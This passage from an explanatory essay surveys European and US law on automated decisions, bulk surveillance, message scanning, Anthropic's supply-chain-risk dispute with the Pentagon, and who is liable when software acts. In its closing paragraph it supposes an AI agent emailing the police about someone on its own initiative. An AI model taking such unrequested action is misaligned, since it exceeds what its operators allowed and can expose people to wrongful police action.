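Under Article 22, a company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows it with safeguards. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, but Article 22 often guarantees that intervention only after the system has acted.

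Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is stricter for police and prosecutors. It prohibits purely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, even with their consent, unless a law authorises the decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin.

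Both articles apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so an operator might try to avoid them by having someone click "approve". The EU court made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score could count as the decision when the officer who signs the order almost always follows it. Because reviewers readily agree with software, this could apply to many systems whose operators believe they have a human in the loop.

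Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Other police uses, such as profiling suspects during an investigation, count as high-risk. Developers must design these high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. Police forces that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

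These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes policing. High-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply by August 2030. Wernick and colleagues find the Act's accuracy requirements vague, and the Act sets no maximum false positive rate. They also note that it permits self-learning systems in policing, although the court's stricter rule for passenger data probably still prevails. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention a company scanning its own users' messages.

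The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, which includes some of the most intrusive systems, such as those of intelligence agencies. The exemption does not override the 2020 ruling, which applies whenever a state makes phone and internet companies process their customers' data, even for national security. But an agency that taps a cable itself, without ordering a company to do anything, is largely outside EU law and is limited instead by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

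### Bulk interception and France's algorithms

In a 2021 ruling on British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces that convention, accepted the practice in principle but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the outset, the agency must assess at each stage whether it is necessary and proportionate, and independent supervisors must be able to review the operation afterwards.

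Britain had violated the convention in three ways. A minister, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. The applications did not describe the categories of selectors the agency would use. Analysts could search for a particular person's email address or phone number without prior internal authorisation.

These safeguards concern who approves a search and who checks it later. The court did not require agencies to measure how often a selector picks out innocent messages, so a supervisor could find that an agency had followed every rule even though almost all its flags were false. But supervisors do have a reason to ask for precision figures, because agencies must justify each stage, and a selector that finds nothing relevant is hard to justify as necessary.

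French law has a more specific check on algorithms. The prime minister authorises each one, at first for two months, after an independent commission gives its opinion. The software may not identify anyone. If it flags a connection that suggests a threat, the service needs further authorisation to learn whose it is. When the service asks to renew the algorithm, it must report how many identifiers the software flagged and assess how relevant those flags were. This is close to Felten's proposal that a judge should be able to stop a search with too many false positives, except that the prime minister decides and the public does not see the figures.

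The French parliament has repeatedly widened the use of these algorithms. In 2021 it let them analyse full web addresses, and in 2024 it let them be used to detect foreign interference. A 2025 law on drug trafficking sought to extend them to organised crime. The Constitutional Council reviewed that law in June 2025 and objected to the analysis of full web addresses. A full address can reveal which article someone read or what they searched for, so it exposes content as well as metadata.

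### How the EU's message-scanning rules lapsed and returned

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a company needs an exemption to scan them for child sexual abuse. A 2021 regulation provided a temporary exemption, which allows scanning but doesn't require it. Companies that scan must keep errors as low as possible and correct them without delay. A person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Known images don't need this confirmation, which is reasonable if hash matching is as accurate as it appears from Google's figures, but risky if a company sets its threshold as loosely as Amazon apparently did.

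The exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed extending it to 3 April 2028, but on 11 March Parliament voted by 458 to 103 to extend it only to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Talks with the Council, which represents national governments, then failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, which confirmed that the exemption would expire. Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension* describes the centre-right EPP's failed attempt to save the rules.

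In July the Council sent the Parliament its own version, and members voted 331 to 304 to treat it as urgent, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. News reports of the main vote on 9 July differ. CyberInsider reported that the Parliament had "approved" the law after a motion to reject it fell short of the required 361 votes.

More members of the European Parliament voted to reject the Council's text than to keep it, by 314 to 276 with 17 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. In March, 311 votes had been enough to reject the extension, but this vote was at second reading, where rejection requires a majority of all members, not only of those voting. The Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) gives that majority as 360, so the 314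 votes fell short. That figure fits the 719 members then in office; a full Parliament of 720 would need 361.

Members amended the Council's text to exclude messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The amendment also protects messages that an app is going to encrypt but has not encrypted yet. Without this protection, a company could scan a message on the sender's phone before encrypting it.

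EU governments adopted the rules on 23 July and exempted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The rules presumably took effect on 31 July, the date the IWF gives. The exemption also fits *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that forcing a messaging service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate.

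The exemption ends scanning on encrypted services, which removes any true positives there along with the false ones. It does not improve accuracy on the services that companies may still scan.

### Intercepted communications in the United States

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. If a targeted foreigner is talking to an American, the government receives the American's words too. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets.

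Congress amended Section 702 in 2024. FBI staff must now get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search the collected messages for information about an American, and they may not search solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as threats to life. The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, but let surveillance the court had already approved continue until that approval ran out.

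These rules govern collection and searching, and none specifically addresses automated assessments. The law defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve stored communications. A classifier that ranked every stored message by how threatening it seemed would need no search term for any particular American, so it is unclear whether the query rules would apply until an analyst opened the results. The law has no equivalent of the European requirement that a person re-examine each flag before it leads to an adverse measure.

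Defense Department policy has a similar gap. Its 2016 manual on intelligence about Americans treats information as collected once an intelligence unit receives it, whether or not the unit keeps it. But it makes an exception for information that only momentarily passes through the unit's computers. If software scanned passing traffic and kept only what it flagged, the exception might cover everything else. This resembles the British government's argument to the European Court of Human Rights that a system harms privacy only when it selects a message. A separate annex governs signals intelligence.

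The department's best-known rule on human control, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not regulate software that supplies suspects' names. It also expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an automatic counterattack of the kind Snowden attributed to MonsterMind.

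American appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open an image that software has flagged but no one has reviewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments with known abuse images, and Google reported them without anyone looking at them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court in California held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, because the officer learned more from the pictures than the match had revealed. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches, reasoning that a reliable hash match leaves almost nothing to discover. Where *Wilson* applies, police can still act on an unreviewed match, but they must first get a warrant from a judge.

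### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can try to fill gaps in the law by contract. Anthropic asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

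The government held that it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It can reasonably argue that elected officials and courts, not a contractor, should decide what surveillance the country permits. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since the armed forces cannot rely on software whose maker might change how it behaves.

Anthropic was concerned that lawful use can include a great deal of surveillance. US agencies can buy records of people's movements, contacts and browsing without a warrant, as the immigration agency did when it bought call data from AT&T. Each record reveals little, and staff could never have read them all, but a language model can combine them into a profile of almost anyone. No American statute specifically forbids this. Congress wrote most of the relevant law before such analysis was practical, so a promise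 to obey the law gives less protection than it appears to.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

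The two decisions can both stand because they concern different statutes. They deal with how the government may treat a supplier that insists on limits. Neither settles whether an agency may use AI to screen in bulk Americans' communications or purchased data about them.

### Who is answerable when a machine acts alone

Software has no legal responsibility in any of these systems. Under the GDPR, responsibility falls first on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If a platform's classifier wrongly closes an account, the platform cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the classifier's vendor. It must compensate the user if it broke the data protection rules and the user suffered damage as a result, unless it can prove that it was in no way responsible. Police forces have a comparable duty under the Law Enforcement Directive.

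Under the AI Act, the developer must make oversight possible and the organisation using the system must provide it. Regulators can fine either, though each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. The Act gives the injured person no separate right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. A new EU directive on defective products includes software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for loss of liberty or reputation alone.

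In the United States, a wrongly flagged person has fewer options. Federal law protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports to NCMEC, unless they acted with malice or recklessness. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. Individual officials are usually immune unless they violated a clearly established right, which is why the pupils in Lawrence lost their claims against school staff.

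Secrecy can prevent a case from starting. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to. The German lawyer who sued the BND failed for much the same reason. The EU court's 2020 ruling offers a partial remedy. If the authorities identify a flagged person to analyse their data further, they must notify that person once doing so no longer endangers the authorities' work.

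Responsibility is least clear when an AI agent emails the police on its own initiative. Under the GDPR, the company that deployed the agent would probably be responsible for sending the personal data, even if nobody there chose to send it. But the email is only an allegation, and if European police arrest someone because of it without checking anything else, the police are responsible for the arrest.
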